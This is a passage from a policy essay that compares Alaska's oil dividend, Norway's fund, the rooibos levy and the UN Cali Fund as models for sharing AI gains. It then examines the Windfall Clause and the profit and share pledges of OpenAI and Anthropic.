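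If the money were payment for work, as the argument from social production holds, paying the child nothing would be no more unfair than leaving a child off a company's payroll, because the child did none of the work. Brennan's point would still apply, though. The number of words a person has posted is a poor measure of what they contributed to a model, perhaps not much better than years of residence as a measure of what someone contributed to Alaska.

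O'Connor's opinion suggests a sensible compromise of paying for contributions when they can be measured reasonably well. A developer that licenses an archive of translations knows what it is buying and from whom, but nobody knows this for most of the web.

Membership in a group is much easier to check than contribution, but paying people by membership also produces odd results. A welder who spent thirty years on the pipeline and then retired to Texas gets no dividend, while a toddler who has lived in Alaska long enough to qualify gets the full amount. Alaska can defend this because the oil belonged to the state and the toddler is a resident. Supporters of an AI dividend would also have to say which group owns the resource. Just as Alaska's dividend excludes the welder, a payment to every American would exclude the farmer in Malawi.

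### Work and poverty

Simon proposed a 70% tax and a payment to everyone, and he wanted experiments to settle whether people would work less under this plan. Alaska has tested the payment without the tax.

Nearly all Alaskans get the dividend, so researchers can't compare them with a similar group in the state that doesn't. Jones and Marinescu built a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted average of other states that resembled Alaska between 1977 and 1981 in employment, age, education and types of industry. To study employment, they used Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. If the real Alaska later diverged from the synthetic one, the dividend might be the reason.

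From 1982 to 2014, the share of people with jobs differed by only 0.1 percentage points between the real Alaska and the comparison. Jones and Marinescu repeated the comparison 1,836 times, covering every state and many starting years, to see how unusual this was. About 94% of these comparisons produced a larger gap. Part-time work was 1.8 percentage points higher in the real Alaska, an increase of 17%, and most of the change seemed to be among married women.

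Based on studies of lottery winners, employment should have fallen by about 1.7 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think the dividend did give people less reason to work, but that people spent it locally, which created jobs. Their evidence for this is indirect, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect on employment runs from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 3.3, so it includes the fall predicted from the lottery studies. The finding on part-time work depends on which states Alaska is compared with. It is no longer statistically significant when the same mix of states is used for both employment and part-time work, and the effect nearly disappears when Washington is the only comparison.

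The study is good evidence that the dividend didn't cause employment to collapse. The average household got about $3,900 a year, so the study doesn't show what would happen if people received enough to live on. It also doesn't show what would happen if the government paid for the dividend with a heavy tax on earnings.

The effects on poverty are clearer. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey of the University of Alaska Anchorage estimated that the Permanent Fund dividend (PFD) lifted about 25,000 people out of poverty in 2015, cutting the number of people in poverty by about a third. Saport (2017) summarises their estimate in *New report from ISER analyzes how PFDs reduce poverty in Alaska*.

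Official surveys miss much of the dividend income that children receive. *A rising tide that lifts all boats* (Berman 2024) corrects for this in census records going back to 1990, and estimates that the dividend reduced the number of poor Alaskans by 20% to 40%. Berman finds that the dividend cut the poverty rate among rural Indigenous Alaskans from 28% to less than 22%. About 10% of children were poor, but without the dividend up to 15% would have been. The effect has weakened since 2000 because the dividend has not kept up with inflation.

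These estimates measure the direct effect of adding the dividend to people's incomes, not whether the state could have reduced poverty more by spending the same money on poor people alone. Paine would not have objected to paying everyone, since he wanted equal payments as compensation for a lost inheritance. But if the main concern is need, an equal payment to everyone is an expensive way to help.

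### The fight over the amount

In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled the next year that lawmakers must approve the payment every year, like other spending. Since 2018 the state has also used the fund's earnings to pay for public services, so a larger dividend now leaves less money for schools and health care. Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980, and the fund supplies more than 66% of the state's general revenue.

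The old formula remains in the law, but lawmakers no longer follow it. It would have paid about $3,800 in 2025, according to Fortune (2025). KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reports that the governor, Mike Dunleavy, had proposed roughly $3,900, and that the $1,000 people received was the smallest dividend ever when adjusted for inflation. Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) puts the expected cost at $685.3 million. This was about 18% of the $3.8 billion the state drew from the fund that year.

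Politics affects the size of the dividend. Since 2020, lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years. In 2022, the state Senate voted for payments of $5,500, the House refused, and people received about $3,200, including money for energy costs. KSTK (2026) reported that the $200 supplement in 2026 came from higher oil revenue during the US-Iran war.

Keithley (2026), in *The Friday column| The fiscal amendment*, argues that withholding part of the dividend protects rich residents, non-residents and oil companies from paying for government. The arithmetic supports at least part of this. The 2025 dividend paid a family of four about $11,200 less than the formula would have, whether the family earned $40,000 or $4 million. An income tax raising the same amount would have taken much less from the poorer family. Defenders of the smaller dividend can answer that poor families also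 depend on public services, which Alaska has no income tax to fund.

Walker ran for governor again in 2026 and proposed ending the dividend with a final payment of $10,000 (Stone, 2026, *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program*). The winner, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, wants to amend the constitutional rules for the fund and says he would consider protecting the dividend as part of a wider deal on its formula and new revenue. Keithley wants the constitution to reserve half of each year's draw for residents. Half of $4.0 billion would be roughly $2,900 each.

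Furendal hoped that people would accept a dividend more readily if they received it as part-owners. That seems true in Alaska, where some residents regard a smaller dividend as money taken from them. But residents' ownership is weak, because they can't sell their share, they lose it if they move away, and a majority of lawmakers can reduce the dividend.

### Norway's fund without a dividend

Norway also saves its oil money, but sends no cheques to individuals. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, values the country's Government Pension Fund Global at roughly $2 trillion. That is around $357,000 for each of Norway's about 5.6 million people, nearly three times the amount per person in Alaska's fund.

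Norway's government puts its net petroleum revenue into the fund and uses part of the fund to help pay for the national budget. Under the government's guideline, withdrawals should average about 3% of the fund's value over time, which is the fund's expected real return. With the fund at $2 trillion, 3% is $60 billion a year, or about $10,700 per Norwegian. Norwegians receive this money as public services and lower taxes instead of direct payments.

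So a country can treat oil as common property without paying a dividend, as Norway does. Norway's approach lets the government spend more on people who are ill or out of work, and people don't have to choose each year between a dividend and money for schools. Alaska's approach lets people decide what to buy and gives them a personal reason to watch what politicians do with the fund. A company that owed the public a share of its gains could therefore pay it to a treasury, and whether the treasury should then send out cheques is a separate question.

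### Oil and knowledge

The comparison with AI is weakest on ownership. Alaska owned the land at Prudhoe Bay before anyone drilled there, and oil companies agreed to pay royalties when they signed their leases. Alaska Natives also claimed much of the land, but Congress extinguished their claims in 1971 in return for $962.5 million and about 44 million acres. By the time the oil flowed, the companies knew whom they had to pay. No government or public body held a similar title to human knowledge, and AI developers signed no lease for it. Individual authors and publishers own some of the text used to train AI, but their rights do not give everyone else a claim.

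Oil also runs out. Every barrel sold leaves less for later Alaskans, so it makes sense to save some of the proceeds for them. Training a model on knowledge doesn't use it up, so a fund would have no loss to replace for later generations. A different reason for saving might apply to AI. If competition eventually erodes the companies' extra profits, as it usually has with past innovations, a government that wanted a share would have to collect it while the profits lasted.

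Location matters for enforcement. An oil company can't move Prudhoe Bay to avoid Alaska's royalties. Norway can tax oil profits at 78% and still attract drilling, partly because companies can deduct their costs. AI companies can move some of their staff and computing abroad, and the knowledge they use is available everywhere. The Hoover Institution essay warns that targeting AI companies could drive activity to other countries. But AI companies' customers are harder to move, so a large country could still tax sales within its borders. Location also helps decide who gets the money from Alaska's oil, but it can't do the same for knowledge such as calculus, which isn't located in any one country.

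A royalty on oil is easy to calculate because oil is sold by the barrel at a market price, whereas knowledge has no standard unit. The stock market puts a price on Anthropic every day, but that price includes its computers, staff, customers and investors' guesses about the future. Nobody has found a way to separate out the part due to published science, and Mill's argument about the scissors gives reason to doubt that anyone could.

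Oil and AI both need private investment. Hoover's essay emphasises that the value of AI depends on continued innovation by private companies. Oil in the ground is also worth little until someone drills for it, and the pipeline from Prudhoe Bay cost about $8 billion. Even so, companies paid $900 million for leases before the field had produced any oil for sale, so the undeveloped resource had a price of its own. No company would pay that much for access to the published literature on neural networks, because its competitors could read it for free. Some collections of data do sell, but when Reddit licensed its data, the money went to Reddit, which controlled the collection.

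### An owner's claim

Alaska's dividend fits the common inheritance argument best. The 1980 law described the state's natural resources as belonging to residents "as Alaskans", and the equal payments follow from that. The dividend doesn't support the argument from social production, since the courts struck down the version that rewarded contributions. Fair play doesn't explain it either, because oil companies don't pay royalties to help maintain a cooperative scheme, and residents don't have to do their part in one to get a dividend.

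But Alaska owned its oil by law, so it never had to prove that the oil was common property, the premise that is hardest to defend in the argument for common inheritance. Its success shows that a government can divide the income from common property equally for more than forty years, but not that knowledge is common property of the same kind.

Any government could also share in AI's gains without claiming a debt, by buying shares in AI companies and paying out the returns. Alaska's fund already invests in companies this way. According to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Committed to Alaskans*, it holds more than $32 billion in listed shares, which it had to acquire like any other investor. But if a government bought AI shares at the market price, the public would get an ordinary investor's return, and the windfall would stay with the people who had bought earlier. Alaska's windfall,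 by contrast, came from land that Congress had granted to the state before anyone knew how much oil was under it.

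## Payments for traditional knowledge and genetic data

Nobody owns human knowledge the way Alaska owns Prudhoe Bay, but two schemes seek payment from companies that use shared knowledge. In South Africa, tea companies pay the San and Khoi peoples for their ancestors' knowledge of the rooibos plant. The Cali Fund, which the United Nations administers, asks companies worldwide to pay for genetic data they can download for free.

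### The rooibos levy

Rooibos is a shrub from south-western South Africa whose leaves make a red herbal tea. The tea now sells at Fortnum & Mason in London, according to Daily Maverick's *Identity, Equity, Clarity* (2026). The San and Khoi lived in the region before European settlers arrived, and they claim to have known the plant's uses first. SAnews' *A cup of Rooibos empowers communities* reports that a study completed in 2015 found that they hold the traditional knowledge of rooibos. Under South African law, this entitled them to negotiate a share of the benefits.

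The tea companies also had a strong reason to negotiate. The University of Cape Town's *San and Khoi claim benefits from rooibos* explains that they worried the government would refuse them a licence to operate if they had no agreement. The talks still took four years. In 2019 the environment minister, Barbara Creecy, described the result in *Launch of Rooibos Traditional Knowledge Industry-Wide Benefit Sharing Agreement* as a one-year pilot in which processors would pay 1.5% of the farm-gate price.

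The farm-gate price is what a processor pays a farmer for rooibos, excluding value-added tax. A processor that buys R1 million worth owes R15,000, whatever the tea later sells for and whether or not it makes a profit.

Ten processors paid just over R12.2 million in levies for the first year, according to the South African government's *Payment of benefits from rooibos to San and Khoi communities a milestone*. That implies they had bought about R813 million worth of rooibos. Engineering News' *Landmark deal to give Khoi and San benefit-sharing levy in Rooibos* had estimated the levy at about R9 million a year, but noted it would vary with prices and volumes. More recently, the levy has brought in about $700,000 a year, according to UCT News' *SA’s small-scale rooibos tea growers not benefitting enough*.

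The processors pay into a government trust fund, and the South African San Council and the National Khoi & San Council each receive half of the money. The councils decide how to spend it and must account for it in an annual report.

### Two councils and many claimants

The 2015 study identified two peoples, so no family had to prove that its own ancestors had brewed the tea. This solved the problem of tracing contributors, but it made the choice of representatives very important.

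Nelson Mandela set up the National Khoi & San Council in 1999 to negotiate constitutional recognition for the Khoi and San, long before it was asked to divide money from rooibos tea. Natural Justice's *The Rooibos Access and Benefit-sharing Agreement* lists the groups the council represents as the San, Griqua, Nama, Cape Khoi and Koranna. The South African government recognises the council as their legitimate representative, although no statute created it.

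The main dispute since then concerns small-scale rooibos farmers, many of whom descend from a mixture of San, Khoi, former slaves and European settlers. They wanted a place in the agreement but got one only through the National Khoi & San Council. UCT News reports that they receive just 5% of the benefits. If that means 5% of the whole levy, it comes to about $35,000 a year for all of them. The farmers also help to pay the levy, because the processors who hand over the money can recover some of it by paying farmers less for their leaves.

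In a policy brief on the agreement, Voices for BioJustice accepts that the rooibos industry drew on San and Khoi knowledge, but adds that many rural communities, farmers, researchers and companies also helped rooibos succeed. The levy pays only the San and Khoi, the first contributors. One defence is that companies and researchers earned money from their work, while the San and Khoi got nothing and lost much of their land. The levy is therefore partly reparation for dispossession. That is a stronger claim than most people have against an AI company, since someone who posted recipes online, for example, has also gone unpaid but has not been dispossessed.

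The brief also recommends that lawmakers set different rules for "bioprospecting", the search for new products in nature, and for ordinary trade in plants. A company that develops a new medicine from a traditional remedy has recently done something it could not have done without the people who knew the remedy. A company selling a tea that has been on the market for generations is further removed from the original discovery, and its payment works more like a tax. AI raises a similar question about whether a developer should pay once, when it trains a model, or for as long as it sells the product.

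The people who discovered the uses of rooibos are long dead, so the agreement also assumes that their peoples inherit the claim. This is easier to accept for the San and Khoi, who still exist as communities, than for everyone who has contributed to mathematics. Among the people whose work trained AI models, the nearest equivalent to a named group may be a profession such as translation, whose associations could negotiate for its members. Most people who write on the web have no such association.

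### The Cali Fund

A company that wanted to use a gene from a tropical plant once had to obtain the plant, and the country where it grew could set terms. Now the company may need only the gene's sequence. Negotiators call this "digital sequence information", which LSE describes as digitised genetic code, such as DNA or RNA, that global databases often supply free of charge. Like most of the text used to train AI, it is non-rival, meaning that one company's use of it leaves no less for others.

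Members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty, agreed to create the fund in November 2024. They asked companies to pay for genetic data but avoided settling who owns it. The founding decision, the Convention's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), recalls that states have sovereign rights over their natural resources, but also notes that in some world views all natural genetic information "belongs to Mother Earth".

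The suggested payment is 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue. It applies to companies whose three-year averages exceed at least two of three limits: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. Universities and public databases pay nothing.

The decision lists seven sectors:

- pharmaceuticals
- food and health supplements
- cosmetics
- animal and plant breeding
- biotechnology
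- laboratory equipment for sequencing and using genetic data
- information, scientific and technical services related to genetic data, "including artificial intelligence".

AI is therefore on the list only where it involves genetic data. A company that trains a model on public DNA sequences to design medicines clearly belongs there. The maker of a general chatbot is a harder case, because companies that don't use the data "directly or indirectly" owe nothing, and the decision doesn't define that phrase. When the members met in Armenia in October 2026, their draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, still only asked for views on what the phrase means.

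At least half of the fund's money should go to needs that indigenous peoples and local communities have identified for themselves, "where appropriate" and subject to national law. Most of the rest is for developing countries, especially for conservation. The biologists who sequenced the organisms and uploaded the data have no claim to payment for that work. The fund mainly supports the people and places that keep the organisms alive, so it resembles fair play more than payment for work.

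### Where a sequence came from

The founding decision gives three criteria for dividing the money among countries: how rich they are in biodiversity, what help they need, and where the organisms behind the sequences came from. The last criterion comes closest to paying contributors, but the negotiators admitted that the records of origin are "often incomplete or unrepresentative".

Better records might not make the result fairer. By one estimate, dividing the money by geographic origin would send nearly half of it to wealthy research economies and only 6% to African states, probably because scientists in rich countries have sequenced many of the organisms near their laboratories. An AI fund that paid people according to how much of their writing appears in training data would similarly favour people who were online early and wrote in English.

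The 2026 draft includes a temporary formula that does not take origin into account. If the fund had $150 million to distribute, half would go to developing countries and those in transition to a market economy. Of that $75 million, $15 million would be shared equally, $7.5 million would be weighted towards countries with lower incomes, and $52.5 million would be divided according to an index of biodiversity. The other $75 million would go to indigenous peoples and local communities, a tenth of it in developed countries. Like Gabriel and Kasirzadeh with AI, the negotiators chose to distribute the money without tracing contributions.

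### $7,085

The fund opened in February 2025, and a spokesperson for the convention said the first contributions might come that spring. Dwyer (2025) reported in *Revealed* that none had come by August. In November, the British company TierraViva AI gave $1,000. Carbon Brief's *Cali Fund aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation* quotes a UK government press release that called the contribution a "major milestone".

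In 2025, the fund received $1,000 and gave out nothing, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report of the Administrative Agent* (2026). It earned $7 in interest and paid a $10 administrative fee, which left $997.

Two more companies had contributed to the Cali Fund by October 20, 2026. Prozomix, also British, gave $5,000, and the Belgian company E-BIOM gave $1,085, bringing the total to $7,085. The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) notes that the fund's designers had said it might raise $1 billion a year. South Africa's tea processors pay about a hundred times as much in one year as the fund collected in its first twenty months.

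Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a think tank in Paris, says a company has little reason to pay when its competitors don't. No country has passed a law to encourage contributions, according to Pakhi Das of the environmental group Plant-for-the-Planet. Companies also want to know how the fund will spend their money, and they fear paying twice because a government might not accept the fund's certificate as proof that they have already shared their benefits.

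The drug industry's international federation blames the scheme's design, which it says overlaps with existing law and rests on a misunderstanding of how companies use genetic data. The worry about paying twice is reasonable. But a company that disliked the suggested rate could have paid less, and no large drug company had given even as much as Prozomix.

A company might also argue that fair play doesn't oblige anyone to be the first to pay into an empty fund. This is a reasonable point about the fund, but the companies would still owe something for the databases, which they benefit from and which scientists do maintain.

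The rooibos industry had no such problem, because the agreement covered the whole industry and processors feared losing their licences. Farmers grow rooibos commercially only in South Africa, so processors also couldn't escape the agreement by moving abroad. Genetic databases, however, are open to companies everywhere, and the United States, home to many of the largest drug and AI companies, has never ratified the convention.

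Landry thinks the small receipts do not settle whether the fund has failed. Its rules are unfinished, and twenty months is a short time for a new international scheme. Companies might give more to a fund with a clear purpose and a well-known list of recipients. But the receipts are strong evidence that a suggested rate raises almost nothing in its early years without a law or an agreement among competitors.

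Countries approved all the major texts at the conference in Armenia, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). The Convention on Biological Diversity draft kept the suggested rates and proposed a working group to report to the next conference, in 2028. The draft allowed the fund to make payments before then only if the fund had raised $150 million, which would take about 35,000 years at the average pace of its first twenty months.

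### Choosing a rate

The San and Khoi and the rooibos industry settled on 1.5% by bargaining, not by measuring how much of the tea's value comes from San and Khoi knowledge. The Cali Fund's negotiators named their rates first and asked for a study of them afterwards. Both schemes therefore avoid having to measure shares, the problem that makes most formulas for pricing data fail. But a bargained rate mainly reflects how much power each side had, so it isn't evidence that the rooibos industry owed 1.5%.

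The base a levy applies to matters as much as its rate. The closest AI equivalent of the farm-gate price is what developers pay for data. A 1.5% levy on the $677.3 million of priced deals that Jia and colleagues found would raise about $10 million. It would not cover the data that developers collected for free, which is most of what people complain about.

A government could apply the Cali Fund's rates to all AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI together had revenue of about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At 0.1% of revenue, they would owe about $27 million for the quarter, or about $108 million a year, which is a little over one cent for each person alive. At 1% of profits, they would owe nothing for that quarter because both made operating losses. A company that can choose between the two rates would pay less by choosing the profit rate whenever its profit margin is below 10%.

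### Keeping open data open

Scientists share genetic data freely because others can then check it and build on it. A charge for each download would discourage such use and might lead people to stop depositing their data. The Cali Fund avoids most of the problem by leaving access free and asking only larger companies that use the data commercially to pay. An AI levy could do the same by charging large developers on their revenue and exempting universities and small start-ups.

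But a charge on a company's whole revenue can still discourage small uses of genetic data. Suppose a cosmetics company with sales of $10 billion has never used genetic data and wants to try it for one face cream. Under the revenue option, its suggested payment would rise from zero to $10 million. If it expected only $5 million in sales from the cream, it would probably drop the idea, at least if the payment were compulsory.

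The 2026 draft recognises that some users make only limited use of the data, and proposes a study of charges based on particular products and services. If the charge were 0.1% of the face cream's sales, the company would owe $5,000. But someone would then have to find out which products relied on genetic data, and companies would have a reason to hide it. A charge on the whole company is easier to collect but may bear little relation to how much of the data it used.

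Some campaigners for small farmers object to the fund for a different reason. They fear that companies will pay the fee and then use AI to find and patent useful genes, including genes in seeds that farmers have saved and developed for generations. A company that pays gets a certificate that frees it from any expectation to share more money that year, but farmers get no protection from its patents. An illustrator who wants her pictures out of a training set could make the same complaint about an AI levy, since it would let the developer keep using them and might send the money to someone else.

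## The Windfall Clause

The Cali Fund asks companies for money now, while their competitors pay nothing. Under the Windfall Clause, an AI developer instead signs a contract to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. It signs before anyone knows which company, if any, will earn that much. Since each company thinks such profits unlikely, the promise costs it little at the time.

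The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, turned it into a detailed proposal, with 1% of world output as a rough threshold for windfall profits. That threshold is so high that a company could gain far more than its investors needed and still owe nothing.

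### Reasons for the promise

Most of the reasons O'Keefe and colleagues give for the clause concern the good it would do, not a debt that AI developers owe. AI might put many people out of work through no fault of their own, and the payments would act as "unemployability insurance". An extra dollar also does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Sharing the gains could prevent unrest and keep a few shareholders from getting too much political power.

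Companies would have their own reasons to sign, such as goodwill among customers and a lower risk that governments will seize their assets. The second motive has a precedent. A mining company in the Belgian Congo had made huge profits from uranium for the atomic bomb. In 1946 it feared nationalisation and offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor refused it because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

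O'Keefe and colleagues only briefly discuss the idea that AI developers owe the public a debt. In reply to the worry that the clause would discourage innovation, they note that the public heavily subsidises AI through basic research, infrastructure and the education of engineers, so it seems appropriate for the public to get some of that investment back. They add in their conclusion that humanity will have borne the risks of developing AI. They don't estimate what the public is owed on either ground, and their proposed rates don't depend on such an estimate.

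One of the paper's precedents looks more like a debt. When American local governments help pay for a sports arena, the contract sometimes gives the public a share if the owners later sell the team at a windfall price. The public put in a known sum and bargained for a return beforehand, but taxpayers who funded research on neural networks made no such bargain.

The plans for spending the money also have little to do with debt. One design is a trust with everyone alive as an equal beneficiary, which would suit the common inheritance argument. Another is a fund whose expert managers would pay for whatever improves lives most. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that the whole plan should be cash for everyone, because preventing malaria, for example, seems to do more good per dollar. That is a sensible reason for a donor, but a debtor has to repay every creditor, including those who need the money least.

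### What it would pay

O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the promise with rates that work like income tax bands. The dollar figures below assume world output of $120 trillion a year, close to its present level.

| Annual profit before tax, as a share of world output | In dollars | Share of the profit in this band given away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
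| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A company with a profit of $1.5 trillion would owe

(1% × $1,080 billion) + (20% × $300 billion) = $70.8 billion.

That is 4.7% of its profit, or about $8.63 a year for each of the 8.2 billion people alive. Alaska's oil dividend paid each recipient more than a hundred times as much in 2025.

AI developers are a long way from owing even this. Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $68 billion, so it would owe nothing even if all of that were profit. O'Keefe and colleagues found that only the oil company Saudi Aramco made enough profit in 2018 to owe anything, and they found no company in history that had reached the 20% band.

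### Why a board could sign

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose law requires directors to act in the company's best interests. Directors may still give to charity if they believe the company will benefit, for instance through goodwill, and courts rarely second-guess them. But the courts expect gifts to be reasonable in size, and as a guide they use the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, 10% of a company's taxable income.

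A windfall payment could exceed that limit. At the illustrative rates, this would happen once profits passed about 1.9% of world output, or $2.3 trillion. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company signed. They compare the promise to a grant of stock options. In 2005 Facebook, which investors had recently valued at $100 million, gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later brought him more than $5.3 billion. Nobody could have known in 2005 that he would gain so much, so the grant was probably reasonable.

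"The Windfall Clause" illustrates how cheap the promise could be with a hypothetical company that, in 2019, has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onward. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year, but the paper puts the expected cost in 2019 at only $649 million, about 60% more than the most generous corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. This figure takes off 10% for each year of waiting. The more usual method, dividing by 1.1 for each year, gives about $1.1 billion.

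This argument gets weaker as the profits get closer. If a company had a 10% chance of owing the same $488 billion a year starting ten years from now, the expected cost would be about $207 billion, and directors could hardly present that as ordinary philanthropy. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise the problem and call their project time-sensitive. Anthropic's directors might have more freedom than most, because the company has a duty to weigh other people's interests.

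A company's signed promise is an ordinary contract if the charity that will distribute the money does something in return, such as setting up programmes and publicising the company's generosity. American courts tend to enforce pledges to charity even when the charity gives nothing in return, though California and New York require that someone has acted on the pledge. Objecting shareholders would probably have only three years from the signing to sue. Even if they had a good case, a court would be reluctant to cancel the rights of an innocent charity.

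### Ways round it

A company that owed trillions would have a strong reason to look for a loophole. In a 2020 critique, later posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike calculated that a company with annual profits of $11 trillion could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the clause for one year. That figure is too high for the illustrative rates. Under those rates, the company would owe about $2 trillion and would have no reason to spend more than that, though $2 trillion could still fund a very large legal effort.

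The simplest way to evade the clause would be to book the profits in a subsidiary or a parent company. O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent and count the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they earn them. A company also could not empty its accounts by paying dividends first, because the law requires it to allow for its debts before paying shareholders.

Reinvestment is harder to deal with, because a company can spend so much of its income on research and computing that little profit remains. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a signatory always keeps at least half of any extra profit, so it has no reason to waste money to avoid paying. But spending that makes the company more valuable isn't wasted, and shareholders can gain from it for years before the charity receives anything. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the accounting rules for later, but want them to allow prudent reinvestment.

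If someone buys the company's shares, the promise survives because the company is still bound by its contracts. Selling only the technology is a greater threat to the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price would count as profit, so the seller would gain nothing unless the buyer paid more than the technology was worth to the seller. This argument fails if the sale happens early. If a developer sold an unfinished system for $100 billion, it would owe nothing because that amount is below the first threshold. A buyer that had never signed the clause would also owe nothing, even if it later earned trillions from the system.

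A contract could forbid such a sale, but *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, argues that this probably wouldn't help much. An English court wouldn't undo a sale to a buyer who had acted in good faith. The charity could sue the developer for damages, but a judge might dismiss the lost trillions as "remote speculation", so breaking the promise could be cheaper than keeping it. The analysis recommends promising shares instead of cash, because courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something unique. The problem is smaller once the profits have arrived, because anyone can then calculate what the company owes.

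The parties to a contract can also normally change it by agreement, so it matters a great deal who runs the charity. If the developer chose the charity's managers, they might agree to a lower rate just as the payments became large. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, as one safeguard, giving an outside group the right to sue managers who neglect the charity's purpose. They also propose letting an independent body release the company from its promise if a well-designed global tax replaced it.

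### Acting too late

Saffron Huang and Sam Manning make a more basic criticism in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*. The clause takes effect only after one company has become extraordinarily rich, and such a company might use its power to overturn the promise or ignore it. They also think governments would probably step in long before a company became that rich. The revenue of the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, peaked at about 0.4% of world output in the 1970s, and the US government still broke it up because it was too powerful.

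Huang and Manning prefer "predistribution", which means spreading ownership and opportunity before the wealth becomes concentrated. Their suggestions include helping more people own shares in AI companies, sharing computing power between countries, and building tools that make workers more capable instead of replacing them.

They understate the payment when they write that a company with profits of 10% of world output would give away about 1.81% of those profits. The company would pay 1.81% of world output, which is about 18% of its profits, or $265 for each person alive. Their main point still holds, because the company would keep the other 82%, minus tax, along with control of its AI.

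O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the clause shares money but not control, and they present it as one tool among several. To help the charity in a lawsuit against so powerful a company, they suggest giving the charity a stake in the company and access to any AI that would give the company an advantage in court. That access would be hard to secure, because the company would have to give up its advantage.

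Predistribution has a practical disadvantage too, because somebody has to pay for it now. The clause is designed to avoid this, but a government could pursue predistribution whether or not any company signed. Someone who shares Furendal's worry about concentrated power would also want a say in how the company behaves, which a cheque for $8.63 does not provide.

### Profits and share prices

The windfall from AI has so far appeared in share prices, not profits. O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated this, and think a version of the clause that depends on market value is "especially promising". A company can't easily lower its market value without upsetting its shareholders. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that a company might then have to pay in a year when it made no profit, but it could pay in newly issued shares.

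Applying the same bands to market value gives a rough idea of the sums. At $1.75 trillion, Anthropic would owe $120.8 billion, or 6.9% of its value. Journalists reported a lower figure of $1.3 trillion for the same day, based on a different way of counting shares. At that value, Anthropic would owe $30.8 billion, about a quarter as much.

Investors might also avoid a company that had signed and instead fund a competitor that hadn't. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting the company issue new shares whose claim on the profits comes before the charity's. Commenting on *FHI Report*, the Effective Altruism Forum post that announced the proposal, a former equity analyst who posts as Larks explained how founders could abuse such an exemption. They could sell exempt shares until the original ones made up only 1% of the company, then buy back that 1%. A coauthor of the proposal replied that the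 best option was probably to issue special shares when the company signed and hold them in trust. These shares would be worth little at first and would be paid last.

Larks also worried that the clause would discourage investment in general. A project that returned 20% before tax would return only 5% after a 25% corporate tax and the clause's top rate of 50%, and few investors would accept that. But the top rate applies only to profits above 10% of world output, and at the clause's 20% rate the return would be 11%. The author agreed that the clause would discourage some innovation, but thought its benefits probably outweighed this.

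### Six years without a signature

In *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (2020), the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether any would do so by 2025. The answer was no, and no developer appears to have signed one since. OpenAI's former cap on its investors' profits was a related idea. Anthropic announced a $200 million fund in June 2026, but according to Fortune (2026) it will pay for research on public policy, and it is not a share of profits.

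A binding contract should hold up better than a voluntary pledge, but companies have to sign it first. O'Keefe and colleagues hoped that small early payments would get companies used to giving and make it harder for them to deny later that they had meant to be bound. But at the illustrative rates, payments start only when annual profit reaches $120 billion. By then a company has much more to lose by signing than it had in 2020.

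In an earlier paper also called *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) argued that the idea was more practical than tax reform because its supporters needed to persuade only individual companies, not political majorities. Some supporters now put more effort into persuading governments. The Windfall Trust, a non-profit, began with a plan for a fund owned by all of humanity that would receive the companies' payments. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes how the fund would have paid a basic income to the poorest people first. In *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*, the Trust instead presents policies for governments to consider and offers to help countries write plans for large-scale job losses.

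## Share pledges by OpenAI and Anthropic

No AI developer has signed the Windfall Clause, but OpenAI and Anthropic have made their own windfall commitments, promising to give away part of their profits or shares if the companies become very valuable. Most of these promises concern shares.

The value of such a pledge depends on whether it binds the company, who controls the money, who benefits, and whether the amount keeps up with the company's gains. Anyone who thinks AI developers owe a debt will also want to know whether the company is repaying that debt or making a gift.

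### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In March 2019 it created a company that could raise money from investors but capped what they could earn. The first investors could get back at most 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later ones. Any returns above the limits would go to the nonprofit, which also controlled the company.

An early investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion. If the investment earned $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would receive the other $500 million. OpenAI said that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and employees.

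The cap came closer than any later pledge to taking only the windfall, but it was generous to investors. Even after allowing for the start-ups that fail, a hundredfold return leaves a lot of windfall in private hands.

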